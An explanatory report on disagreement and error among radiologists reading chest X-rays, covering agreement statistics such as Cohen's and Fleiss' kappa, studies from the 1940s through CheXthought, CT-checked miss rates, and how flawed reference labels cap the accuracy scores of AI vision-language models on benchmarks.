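# Disagreement among radiologists reading chest X-rays, and the limit it sets on AI accuracy scores

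## How are chest X-rays read, and how is agreement measured?

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, is a flat image of the shadows that the organs of the chest cast on a detector when X-rays pass through the body. It is one of the most common examinations in medicine and usually the first for a patient with chest pain, a cough or shortness of breath. A radiologist, a physician who specializes in interpreting medical images, reads the image and writes a report. Two radiologists often report different findings from the same X-ray, and a later scan or laboratory test sometimes shows that both were wrong. Most benchmarks that score AI models on chest X-rays use radiologists' readings as the correct answers, so these disagreements and errors can affect the scores.

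### The image and the reading

Air stops few X-rays, so healthy lung looks dark. Bone, fluid and soft tissue stop more and look pale. Everything in the beam's path adds to the same spot on the picture, so a rib, a blood vessel and a small tumor can overlap. *A Systematic Approach to Chest Radiographic Analysis* (Klein and Rosado-de-Christenson, 2019) describes a 25-year-old woman whose frontal radiograph shows a vague pale area over the lower right lung that looks like disease in the middle lobe. A side view shows that her breastbone curves inward, which is harmless to the lung and explains the pale area.

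Bombiński, Szatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks*, measured how much of the lung overlaps other structures on a chest X-ray. They took computed tomography (CT) scans, which record the chest in three dimensions, from 55 healthy people and flattened each one into a synthetic radiograph. Two radiologists then outlined the lungs on the flat images in the usual way, along the edges of the heart, the diaphragm and the mediastinum (the central compartment between the lungs). On average, 27.3% of the lung volume fell outside the outlines, with a higher share on the left (32.9%) than on the right (about 23%). X-rays still pass through that hidden lung, so a tumor there may leave some trace, but it has to stand out against the heart or the liver. The 27% figure measures overlap, not how often disease is missed.

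A careful reader first checks the quality of the image, because a shallow breath can look like lung disease, and a patient who has turned slightly or moved can hide it. The reader then examines any tubes and wires, the chest wall, the heart and mediastinum, the roots of the lungs, the lungs themselves, the airways, the pleura (the membrane around the lungs) and the diaphragm. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, stresses that interpretation also depends heavily on the patient's history, present condition and earlier images, and describes the resulting report as an opinion that nobody should expect to be definitive.

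Reports contain both findings, which are things visible on the image, such as fluid around the lung, and diagnoses, which name the disease behind them. The standard vocabulary distinguishes the two. Bankier et al. (2024), in *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging*, define "opacity" as any nonspecific area that stops more X-rays than it should, and "consolidation" as lung in which fluid or other material has replaced the air. Neither word implies a cause, whereas "pneumonia" is a diagnostic term that typically means infection. The glossary lists "infiltrate", a word many doctors have used loosely for an opacity, as obsolete.

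The same finding on a chest X-ray can fit several diagnoses. When air spaces have filled throughout both lungs, Klein and Rosado-de-Christenson list edema, hemorrhage and pneumonia as possible causes; when a single lobe has filled, the possible causes include pneumonia and a form of lung cancer. Two readers can therefore see the same thing and write down different diseases. They can also both write "pneumonia" while pointing at different parts of the lung. A test that treats "consolidation" and "pneumonia" as the same kind of label mixes a finding with a diagnosis, and only the finding can be determined from the image alone.

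### Discrepancy, error and the reference standard

A discrepancy is any difference between two readings. It may or may not involve an error, and radiologists define error differently. Brady gives the commonly accepted definition of an interpretive error as a reading that departs substantially from the consensus of one's peers, but admits that this is loose. The review *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, which traces the idea through human radiology, defines an error more strictly, as a reading that is incorrect according to an appropriate reference standard. The stricter definition is better for judging machines, because under the looser one, a reader who spots a real tumor that every colleague missed has made an error.

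A reference standard is the answer treated as correct when someone scores a reader or a model. The standard that takes the least work is the single report a radiologist wrote when the image was first read. A panel takes more work because several readers interpret each image and then settle their differences by vote, by discussion or by passing the image to another reader, a step known as adjudication.

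A panel's rules affect its results. *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study* (McCollum, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) describes a panel of eight physicians who read 9,723 radiographs of young children with suspected pneumonia. Two readers, drawn at random, interpreted each image. If they disagreed, a third reader decided, and if the third agreed with neither, an expert decided. Partway through, the team added a rule that the expert would also review any image on which the third reader had found no pneumonia, including the earlier ones. With this rule, the share of the same images that the panel classified as pneumonia rose from 16.6% to 21.3%.

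Some reference standards do not depend on reading the radiograph, such as a CT scan, a bacterial culture, tissue under a microscope, or what happens to the patient over the following months. These are stronger evidence about the patient, although Brady notes that pathology seldom settles whether a radiologist erred. They also make the reader's task harder, because they can reveal disease that the radiograph does not show. For example, a CT scan may show a small nodule behind the heart that left no usable trace on the radiograph. A reader who reported nothing there would be wrong about the patient despite having read the image as well as anyone could. Some diseases have no such test. McCollum and colleagues point out that pneumococcal pneumonia lacks a diagnostic reference standard, which is why the World Health Organization wrote rules for reading the radiograph instead.

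### Measures of accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all images on which the reader's answer matches the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that the reader correctly marks as positive, and specificity is the share of images without the finding that the reader correctly marks as negative.

Accuracy alone is misleading when a finding is rare. If 3 radiographs in 1,000 show it, someone who answers "no" every time is 99.7% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. That person's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

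Many models give each image a number instead of a yes or no, and the developer picks a threshold above which the number counts as yes. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding gets a higher number than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who answers only yes or no produces a single point on the graph, which is hard to compare directly with a model's AUC.

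### Measures of agreement

Measures of agreement compare readings with each other and need no reference standard. Inter-reader agreement is how closely different people's readings of the same image match. Intra-reader agreement is how closely one person's two readings of the same image match, usually made weeks apart.

Suppose two readers look at 100 radiographs and say whether each shows a certain finding.

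| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| First reader: no | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 85 images, so the observed agreement is 0.85. Some of that would have happened anyway. Had each reader kept to the same proportion of yes answers but handed them out at random, both would have said yes on 0.18 × 0.17 = 0.031 of the images and no on 0.82 × 0.83 = 0.681, for a chance agreement of about 0.711. Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers got from chance toward perfect agreement:

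$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.711}{1 - 0.711} \approx 0.48$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that kappa is easier to understand in terms of disagreement. These two readers disagreed about half as often (0.52 times) as expected by chance.

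Researchers often translate kappa into words. Boëchat, Mello and colleagues (2010), in *Intra and interobserver reliability of the interpretation of high-resolution computed tomography*, use a common scale on which anything below 0.20 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is moderate and 0.60 to 0.79 is substantial. The words are less stable than they look, because kappa depends on how common the finding is. Keep the 15 disagreements from the example, 8 one way and 7 the other, and change only how the 85 agreements divide between yes and no:

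| Both yes | Both no | Chance agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 75 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.92 |

Raw agreement is 85% in every row, but the kappa rating ranges from substantial to poor. When a finding is rare, both readers say no nearly all the time, so their answers would nearly always match by chance. In the bottom row, chance accounts for 84 of the 85 points, so kappa is close to zero. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains this effect, which statisticians call the kappa paradox.

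The last two columns partly resolve it. Positive agreement is twice the number of images on which both readers said yes, divided by their total number of yes answers. In the original example that is 20 out of 35, or 0.57. Negative agreement is the same calculation for no. In the bottom row the readers agree very well about which images are clear but hardly ever about which ones show the finding, and a single figure cannot show both.

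Another remedy is the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at one half whatever the readers do. It would be 0.70 in all three rows. PABAK equals twice the observed agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the raw percentage, and it can make agreement look much better than it is. In the Bangladesh study, the two primary readers agreed 98% of the time on whether an image was good enough to interpret, with a kappa of 0.25 and a PABAK of 0.97. But of the 190 images that at least one reader called uninterpretable, both did so for only 28, a positive agreement of about 0.26. The low kappa was the better guide, because the readers mostly did not agree on which images to discard.

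With more than two readers, "agreement" could mean that all of them give the same answer or that most do, but studies usually average agreement over every pair of readers. Fleiss' kappa does this and estimates chance agreement from how often each answer was given across all readers, so the same people need not read every image. Some studies of AI labels combine several measures. *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, which examined how consistently readers labeled chest X-rays for a planned AI system, used PABAK for pairs of readers, a many-reader kappa that also fixes the chance level in advance, and specific agreement. Kappas from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same version of kappa and the findings were about equally common.

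None of these figures shows which reader was right. If the second reader in the example is the reference standard, the first has an accuracy of 85%, a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 90%. If the first is the reference standard, the second has the same accuracy, a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 91%. Two readers can also agree because they both missed the same thing. Kundel and Polansky, in *Measurement of observer agreement*, say that agreement can substitute for accuracy only occasionally and "with great care". Papers on AI routinely make this substitution, often without comment. Vanbelle and colleagues note that the F1 score, a popular measure in machine learning, is the same as positive agreement. When the correct answers come from a radiologist's report, a model's F1 score is its positive agreement with that radiologist.

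### Vision-language models

A vision-language model, or VLM, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. General-purpose chatbots that accept pictures are VLMs, and some developers train VLMs specifically on medical images. Researchers test them on chest X-rays in three ways. In labeling, the model marks each finding on a fixed list as present or absent. In question answering, it responds to a question such as whether there is fluid around the left lung, and a program or a person checks the response against a stored answer. In report writing, it drafts the whole report, and the score depends on how closely the draft matches a radiologist's, in wording or in the findings a program extracts from both.

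A benchmark's stored answers are its answer key, and for all three tasks they usually come from someone's reading of the image. Few keys involve rereading every radiograph, because expert labeling is slow. Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*, describe how large language models can now turn existing clinical reports into labels in bulk, with no custom training for each task. This removes much of the labor, but the labels still depend on the original reading and omit whatever the reader missed.

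A model that read every chest X-ray correctly would still lose points wherever the answer key was wrong. This report examines whether disagreement among radiologists therefore caps the score any model can reach. If it does, a model that appears to have stalled below 100% may be limited by errors in its answer key.

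## How much do radiologists disagree?

Since the 1940s, researchers have measured how often two readers disagree about the same chest X-ray. The rate varies widely from one finding to another, and some of the variation comes from readers' wording rather than from what they see.

### The tuberculosis films of the 1940s

The first large measurement of disagreement was a by-product of a study of film. Lysen (2023) recounts in *Errors and fallibility in radiology* that the US Veterans Administration had collected a huge number of chest X-rays by the end of the Second World War and wanted to know which type of film was best for finding tuberculosis. Carl Birkelo and colleagues X-rayed about 1,200 people, the entire population of one Veterans Administration institution, on four types: 35-millimeter film, a larger stereoscopic film, a paper negative and the standard 14-by-17-inch celluloid film.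 Five radiologists and chest specialists met beforehand to agree on terms. Each then read all four sets independently, and read the celluloid films again two to three months later.

The number of cases found varied little with the type of film but a lot with the reader. The study's statistician, Jacob Yerushalmy, gave the details in an article printed with Public Health Reports' *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques* (1947). From the same 1,256 celluloid films, one reader picked out 56 as suggestive of tuberculosis, another 100, and a third, whom Yerushalmy calls N, 59. On each of the other three types of film, N then failed to report tuberculosis in 24% to 30% of those 59 people, which made the other films look inferior. But on his first reading of the celluloid films, N had also missed 22% of the ones he called positive on his second, so most of the other films' apparent weakness came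 from his own inconsistency.

Five readers each read four films of every person, giving 20 readings per person. Of the 262 people with at least one positive reading, 171 had five or fewer, and only 21 had all 20. Yerushalmy treated the 62 people with a majority of positive readings as true cases, and found that a simple model fitted their readings tolerably well. In the model, 21 people had lesions so obvious that nobody missed them on any film, and each reading of the other 41 had about a 28% chance of being negative. Nobody had proof of who had tuberculosis, so a "miss" here means only a negative reading for someone whose readings were mostly positive.

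*On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (Garland, 1949) followed up the study. Lysen summarizes the two reports as showing that readers disagreed with one another in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in about 20%. These percentages make sense as shares of the films that someone read as positive. They cannot be shares of all 1,256 films, because a reader who called 56 films positive and one who called 100 positive could have differed on at most 156, or 12%, and only if they had no positive film in common. Most people in a survey have clear lungs, and readers mostly agree on those films, so a benchmark in which half the images show disease can contain far more disagreement per image than a screening program does.

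Groups in Denmark and the Netherlands repeated the work almost immediately. According to Lysen, highly experienced radiologists who read and reread survey films consistently showed the same degree of variability. A 1949 study of coal miners in south Wales found that readers disagreed on which lungs were normal and which showed enough dust disease to qualify the miner for compensation.

### Pneumonia and tuberculosis in later studies

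Pneumonia adds a difficulty, because readers have to decide what counts as pneumonia as well as whether they see anything. *Standardized interpretation of paediatric chest radiographs for the diagnosis of pneumonia* (Cherian, Mulholland and colleagues, 2005) explains that this mattered to the World Health Organization (WHO) because vaccine trials counted pneumonia cases on children's radiographs. Readers varied so much that a standard method would make the trials easier to compare. The WHO scheme has four categories. "End-point consolidation" is a dense opacity that fills part or all of a lobe, or a whole lung. "Other infiltrate" covers patchy or lace-like shadows too slight to count as end-point consolidation. The other two are pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) and no pneumonia.

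Elemraid, Muller and colleagues applied the scheme to 169 children treated for pneumonia in northern England (*Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, 2014). Hospital radiologists had written ordinary reports with access to the clinical history. One senior radiologist then reread every film without seeing those reports. The two readings fell into different categories for 37 children (22%), with a kappa of 0.70. The second reader confirmed 47 of the 48 films first reported as lobar (dense consolidation) but reclassified 21 of the 43 first reported as patchy. Disagreement was more common in children under five (26%) than in older ones (11%).

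In 17 of the 37 disagreements, both readers saw something abnormal but described its pattern differently. If we count only whether they called each film normal or abnormal, they disagreed on 20 films, or 12%. Kappa rises only from 0.70 to about 0.72, because readers with two categories agree by chance more often than readers with four. The rate of disagreement would therefore differ greatly between a benchmark that scores "abnormal" and one that scores "patchy infiltrate", even if their published kappas were similar.

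The first reports mentioned effusion in 17 children, and the second reader confirmed all 17 and added 20 more. Elemraid and colleagues treat the second reading as the gold standard, but it is one more opinion, so the 20 extra effusions do not prove that the first reports were wrong. The first radiologists may have seen some small effusions and left them out of a report about pneumonia, whereas the second reader was working for a study that recorded effusion as present or absent on every film.

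Other studies of children have found less agreement. *The utility of chest x-ray and lung ultrasound*, a review of research in low- and middle-income countries, lists six studies with kappas from 0.15 to 0.7. Agreement was highest on consolidation that met the WHO definition and lower on "other infiltrates". In an Ethiopian study, two senior radiologists using a standard checklist reached 0.45 for consolidation and 0.65 for effusion. In another, junior doctors reached only 0.2 after the researchers removed the films with clear lobar pneumonia or effusion, because much of the agreement, as in the 1940s, came from the obvious cases.

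Readers still disagree about tuberculosis too. Among clinicians in Russia reading films for tuberculosis, kappa was only 0.38 for whether a film was abnormal and 0.39 for whether it showed the disease, although radiologists agreed with one another more than other specialists did. *Chest Radiographs for Pediatric TB Diagnosis* reports poor to moderate agreement even among experts. It suggests that vaccine trials in infants, which actively look for cases, catch the disease before it produces clear signs.

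*Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* reports agreement on a finding separately from agreement on the diagnosis. It uses intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in readings comes from differences between patients rather than between readers. Like kappa, they run from about 0 to 1. In a group of 218 children from places where tuberculosis is common, the correlation was 0.62 for whether the air spaces had filled, but only 0.29 for whether the film was consistent with tuberculosis. In another group of 674 children from places where the disease is rare, the figures were 0.65 and 0.31.

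Radiologists don't always agree with their own earlier readings more than they agree with colleagues. In *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays of children*, a study from Colombia, radiologists read films of 278 children who lived with a tuberculosis patient. Nearly 92% of the films were normal, so overall agreement of 91.3% gave a kappa of only 0.51. The three readers' kappas with their own earlier readings were 0.86, 0.51 and 0.68. The second reader matched the first on 90% of films but matched his or her own earlier reading on only 84%. If that reader's labels were the answer key for a model, some of the model's mismatches with the key would depend on which day the reader made it.

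### CheXthought

*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected readings on a much larger scale. Its 501 readers were from 71 countries; 222 were fully trained radiologists, and the rest were residents or fellows. The 50,312 images came from CheXpert Plus, a public collection that pairs chest X-rays with radiologists' original reports. Readers talked through each image while moving the cursor over the area they were describing. Software transcribed their speech, and they corrected the transcripts.

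The agreement figures come from these transcripts rather than from a form. Sharma and colleagues extracted 59 kinds of finding and mapped most of them onto 14 standard labels. They counted a label as positive if the reader explicitly said the finding was present, and as negative if the reader did not mention it. The method therefore measures whether two readers mentioned the same finding, which is not quite the same as whether they would agree if asked directly. It also forces hedged statements into a yes or a no. Readers used words such as "likely" or "cannot exclude" in 78% of the transcripts that mentioned pneumonia, against 48% of those that mentioned pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

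The team calculated Fleiss' kappa for each label, using the 22,712 images with more than one reading. These images had 47,297 readings in total, so most had two, though some had as many as 36 readers. Kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax, 0.90 for pleural effusion and 0.89 for an enlarged heart. It was 0.61 for consolidation, 0.44 for lung opacity, 0.36 for a widened heart and mediastinum, and 0.30 for pneumonia.

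When a finding is rare, two readers will almost never both mention it by chance, so kappa is close to positive agreement. Pneumothorax appeared in 1.8% of all the transcripts and pneumonia in 1.2%. If those shares also hold for the images with several readings, when one reader mentioned a pneumothorax, the other did too about 92% of the time, compared with only about 31% for pneumonia.

#### Vague labels or rare findings?

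Rarity alone can lower kappa, but Sharma and colleagues argue that vague labels lowered it more. Readers mentioned fractures in fewer than 1% of transcripts and still reached a kappa of 0.70. They mentioned a widened heart and mediastinum about five times as often, with a kappa of 0.36. The lowest kappa, 0.23, was for "pleural other", a catch-all for thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the pleura. Readers tended to name the specific change instead of using that label.

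The way words were mapped to labels probably added to the disagreement. "Infiltrate" counted as lung opacity, while "consolidation" and "pneumonia" each had their own label. Three readers could see the same pale patch, each describe it with a different one of these words, and disagree on three labels. A model scored against an answer key with the same labels would lose points for choosing a different word from the key.

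The comparison rules out rarity as the main explanation, but it does not show how much vague definitions contribute, because the labels also differ in other ways. For example, a displaced rib is both easier to see and easier to define than a faint haze. To separate the effect of visibility from that of definition, researchers would have to have the same films read under both loose and strict definitions, which CheXthought did not do.

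#### How independent were the readings?

The high kappas may overstate how much readers would agree from the image alone. To mimic ordinary practice, the software let readers open the original report after about two minutes. At least three quarters of the readings took two and a half minutes or longer, so in most of them the reader could have consulted the report before finishing. Two people who had read the same report would tend to agree more than two people who had seen only the image.

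The paper also reports disagreement rates that are hard to reconcile with its kappas. To test a model that predicts disagreement, Sharma and colleagues measured how often readers disagreed on 300 held-out images. Of the nine labels they list, pneumothorax had the highest rate, at 37.6%, compared with 32.6% for pneumonia. But a kappa of 0.92 on a finding that 1.8% of readings mention implies that two readers disagree on about 0.3% of images. Either readers disagreed far more on the 300 images than on the rest, or the team calculated the rate differently, for example by counting only the images on which somebody mentioned the finding. The paper does not explain the difference. The kappas are based on many more images, but 0.92 is best read as the result of one method of counting, not as a general measure of agreement on pneumothorax.

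#### Agreement with the original reports

Sharma and colleagues also compared the new readings with the original reports. For each label, they calculated how often the new readers mentioned the finding in images whose original report recorded it.

| Finding | Kappa between new readers | Share of reported findings that new readers mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 82.5% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 | 74.1% |
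| Lung opacity | 0.44 | 70.9% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 | 55.4% |
| Fracture | 0.70 | 46.8% |
| Consolidation | 0.61 | 41.9% |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 37.4% |

Pneumothorax stands out because the new readers agreed with one another almost perfectly about it (kappa 0.92) but mentioned it in only 55.4% of the readings where the original report had recorded it. They must have left out largely the same cases. If each reader had independently overlooked 45% of the reported cases, two readers would have disagreed on about half of them, and kappa would have been nearer 0.55.

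One possible reason is that the original radiologist knew more. A radiologist who sees "check for pneumothorax after lung biopsy" on the request knows where to look, and without that note could easily miss a thin rim of air at the top of the lung. CheXthought offers some support for this explanation, since readers who referred to the clinical history matched the original report on pneumothorax 16 percentage points more often than readers who did not, the largest difference for any label. However, the two groups often read different images. When Sharma and colleagues compared readers of the same image, the advantage across all findings was 1.4 points. Much of the 16-point difference may therefore reflect easier or better-documented cases.

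Earlier films could matter in the same way. A radiologist who saw a large pneumothorax yesterday will look for what remains of it today. The CheXthought readers saw a patient's images in order when the collection held several. But judging from the counts of patients and studies, roughly 40% of the studies had no earlier one in the set. For those studies, the original radiologist may have had an earlier film that the new readers didn't see.

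The reports' labels could also be wrong. A program that misread "the pneumothorax has resolved" as a pneumothorax would add a finding that careful readers would all leave out. This would produce the same combination of high agreement among the new readers and low agreement with the report's label. Sharma and colleagues did not test how much each explanation contributes.

The comparison doesn't show whether the original reports or the new readings were right. The original radiologist had more information, but the new readings came from several people, who all had at least the option of consulting the report. Fully trained radiologists matched the reports least, at 61.4%, and fellows matched them most, at 71.2%, although the fully trained radiologists agreed with one another more than any other group did. If the reports were close to the truth, the most experienced readers should have matched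 them best.

### Agreement by finding

The next table compares CheXthought with three studies that used different readers, films and measures. In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, Navuluri, Kipchirchir and colleagues (2026) obtained three independent readings of 240 films from a Kenyan hospital: one from an American radiologist, one from a Kenyan radiologist and one from two American lung specialists working together. In *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, Rudolph, Fink and colleagues (2021) had nine doctors in Munich rate 563 emergency X-rays from 0 to 4 for each of four conditions, separately for each side of the chest. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which shows how similarly the doctors ranked the images and is 1 when the rankings are identical. The last column gives the intraclass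 correlations from *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis*.

| Finding | CheXthought (Fleiss' kappa) | Kenya (Fleiss' kappa) | Munich (Kendall's W, left / right side) | Children with suspected tuberculosis (intraclass correlation, common / rare setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.71 | – |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.80 |
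| Enlarged heart | 0.89 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Fracture | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 | – | – | – |
| Consolidation or filled air spaces | 0.61 | – | – | 0.62 / 0.65 |
| Nodule or other lung lesion | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.42 | – |
| Lung opacity or infiltrate | 0.44 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | – | 0.53 / 0.57 | – |
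| Cavity in the lung | – | 0.31 | – | 0.00 / 0.53 |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | – | 0.16 | – | 0.20 / 0.27 |

The order of findings within a column is more informative than a comparison across columns, and an average across a row would be meaningless. The Kenyan readers worked from tablet photographs of films on a light box, and they could answer "possible" for many findings, which gave them more ways to disagree. Even within the study of children, agreement on cavities ranged from none in one group to moderate in the other.

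In every study that measured them, agreement was among the highest for pneumothorax and effusion and among the lowest for lymph nodes. The Munich ratings suggest one reason. Rudolph and colleagues found that doctors treated pneumothorax as a yes-or-no question, mostly choosing 0 or 4, but often gave effusion and pneumonia a 1, 2 or 3. Agreement was also lower on the left side than on the right for everything except pneumothorax. Rudolph and colleagues attribute this to the heart, which covers much of the left lung, whereas the air of a pneumothorax usually collects at the top or the side.

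Readers agreed more about pneumonia in the Munich study than in CheXthought, but the two studies measured agreement differently and set different tasks. The Munich doctors had to rate every image for pneumonia, whereas the CheXthought readers had to mention it unprompted.

### What training and shared definitions change

Training improves agreement, though most of the gain seems to come early. In CheXthought, kappa across all 14 labels was 0.68 among second-year residents and 0.79 among fully trained radiologists, with everyone else in between. In Munich, the larger gap was between radiologists and other doctors. For suspicious nodules, the correlation between the ratings of board-certified radiologists and those of residents from other specialties was only 0.30 on the left side and 0.36 on the right. The radiology residents agreed among themselves slightly more than the board-certified radiologists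 did on almost every finding.

Practice with a scoring system does not necessarily improve agreement. In *Early chest x-ray severity assessed by the MBrixia score* (Jensen, Marandi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists scored 86 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, grading 12 lung zones from 0 to 3. Kappa, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 overall. It was 0.56 between the two senior readers and about 0.44 between each of them and the resident, a difference that could be due to chance. The readers agreed no better on the second half of the X-rays than on the first.

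Shared definitions can improve agreement, but large disagreements may remain. According to *The utility of chest x-ray and lung ultrasound*, one group of readers agreed more after training in the WHO criteria, and also reported less serious disease. But large disagreements remained among the five tuberculosis readers of the 1940s, who had settled their terms in advance, and in the study by Elemraid and colleagues, who held a workshop on the doubtful categories before applying the WHO scheme. Elemraid and colleagues suggest that the disagreement is partly due to the scheme, because it still uses the obsolete term "infiltrate".

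Broadening the definition of pneumonia can also raise agreement, because it changes what readers have to judge. Elemraid and colleagues cite a study in which readers agreed more once any infiltrate counted as pneumonia, so they no longer had to decide whether a shadow was dense enough. A stricter definition, however, can miss cases. Elemraid and colleagues also cite an analysis of a South African vaccine trial, which concluded that the WHO criteria could understate the vaccine's effect on pneumococcal pneumonia by up to 63% because they leave out less distinct pneumonia.

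## How often do readers miss disease, and why?

Researchers need evidence from outside the X-ray to measure how often readers are all wrong, because comparing readers with one another shows only how often they disagree. This evidence can be a CT scan of the same chest or a later biopsy that proves lung cancer.

### Lung cancers on earlier films

When a patient turns out to have lung cancer, radiologists can go back to the earlier X-rays and look for the tumor. Quekel (1999), in *Miss rate of lung cancer on the chest radiograph in clinical practice*, did this at a large community hospital in the Netherlands. All the patients had non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common group of lung cancers, confirmed by tissue samples. Of the 396 patients with complete sets of films, 259 had a tumor that appeared as a nodule. According to Longo (1999), in *The Miss Rate of Lung Cancer in Chest Radiograph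 Interpretation*, three radiologists reviewed the films of those 259 patients and agreed that the original readers had missed a detectable tumor in 49 of them, or 19%.

The missed tumors had a median diameter of 16 mm, compared with 40 mm for the detected ones. Other structures overlapped 71% of the missed tumors and 2% of the detected ones. The median delay in diagnosis was 472 days when a tumor was missed and 29 days when it was detected. During the delay, 21 of the 49 missed tumors advanced from stage T1 to stage T2.

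Other studies give much higher figures. Brady cites a 1983 study by Muhm and colleagues in which 90% of the lung cancers that radiologists found by X-ray screening were visible in retrospect on earlier films, in one case 53 months earlier. Heelan reviewed 102 tumors found at routine annual screening and saw evidence of cancer on earlier films in 65% of the patients. Longo puts the range in the literature at 25% to 90%.

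The figures differ partly because patients in some studies had more earlier films. People in a screening program are X-rayed repeatedly, so a slow-growing tumor has several chances to leave a faint trace before anyone reports it. Many of Quekel's patients probably had their first X-ray when the tumor was already large. Muhm's 90% is the share of detected cancers that had left a trace on an earlier film, not the chance that a radiologist will miss a cancer on a given film.

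Hindsight also inflates these figures. A reviewer who knows that the patient has cancer and has seen the later film knows where to look and what to look for. Brady cites a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues that measured this effect using earlier mammograms of women who later proved to have breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know the outcome identified signs of cancer in 41% of cases, and reviewers who knew about the later findings identified them in 75%. An uninformed reader would therefore have overlooked nearly half of what looked visible in retrospect.

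When reviewers look only at films of cancer patients, false alarms also have no consequences. Any faint shadow in the right place counts as a missed tumor. In daily work, radiologists see similar shadows in healthy people, caused by blood vessels or the ends of ribs, and cannot order a CT scan for every one. A fairer test would mix the early films of cancer patients with films of people who stayed healthy, without telling readers which were which.

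Quekel's reviewers knew that every patient had cancer, so the 19% miss rate probably overstates how often readers missed tumors that a careful reader would have caught. It also understates how often chest X-rays fail to reveal lung cancer, because it doesn't count tumors that left no visible trace as misses.

### Pneumonia checked by CT

CT can expose errors in both directions. It may show an opacity that the X-ray reader did not report, or no opacity where the reader reported one. Self, Courtney and colleagues (2012), in *High Discordance of Chest X-ray and CT for Detection of Pulmonary Opacities*, studied 3,423 adults who had both examinations in 12 American emergency departments. Radiologists had read all the images as part of ordinary care. Research assistants then searched the reports and counted an image as positive if its report mentioned an opacity, infiltrate, consolidation, pneumonia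 or bronchopneumonia. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of patients:

| | Opacity on CT | No opacity on CT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity on X-ray | 83 | 226 | 309 |
| No opacity on X-ray | 108 | 3,006 | 3,114 |
| Total | 191 | 3,232 | 3,423 |

The X-ray's sensitivity was 43.5% (83 of 191), and only 27% of the opacities reported on X-ray were also reported on CT (83 of 309). The two examinations agreed in 90% of patients, but reporting no opacity in every patient would have matched CT in 94%.

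Not all of the 226 apparent false alarms were reading errors. Self and colleagues suggest that a shallow breath, poor positioning or a temporary collapse of some lung tissue could create an apparent opacity that had gone by the time of the CT scan. The counting method may have added others, because the same pale area counted as no opacity if the CT radiologist called it "atelectasis". However, radiologists reading the CT scans could look at the earlier X-ray, which would tend to make the two reports agree more.

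X-rays did better in a French study of patients whose doctors already suspected pneumonia. Yann-Erick Claessens and colleagues enrolled 319 adults in four emergency departments and gave them a CT scan soon after the X-ray (Nadler 2016, *Early Chest CT Can Improve Treatment for Community-acquired Pneumonia*). Le Bel, Pelaccia and colleagues, who used the same patients in *Impact of emergency physician experience on decision-making*, explain that doctors enrolled people based on their symptoms, before the X-ray, to avoid leaving out those with normal X-rays.

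CT showed an infiltrate in 40 of the 120 patients whose X-ray showed none, and ruled out pneumonia in 56 of the 188 whose X-ray showed one. If those 56 count as false positives, X-ray had a sensitivity of 77% (132 of 172), and 70% of its positive readings were correct (132 of 188).

Differences between the two studies could explain much of the gap between 44% and 77%. Self's patients came from a study of suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and fewer than 6% had an opacity on CT. More than half of the French patients had one, and their pneumonia may have been more extensive. The French radiologists also recorded their findings in a standard format, while the Americans wrote ordinary reports, where they could leave out a faint shadow that seemed unimportant.

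CT did not settle every case either. Three experts reviewed each French patient's records, including the CT scan, and ruled out pneumonia in 32.9% of patients. The share rose to 38.2% when they also considered what happened over the next 28 days. Because the experts had seen the scans, their verdicts are not an independent test of CT.

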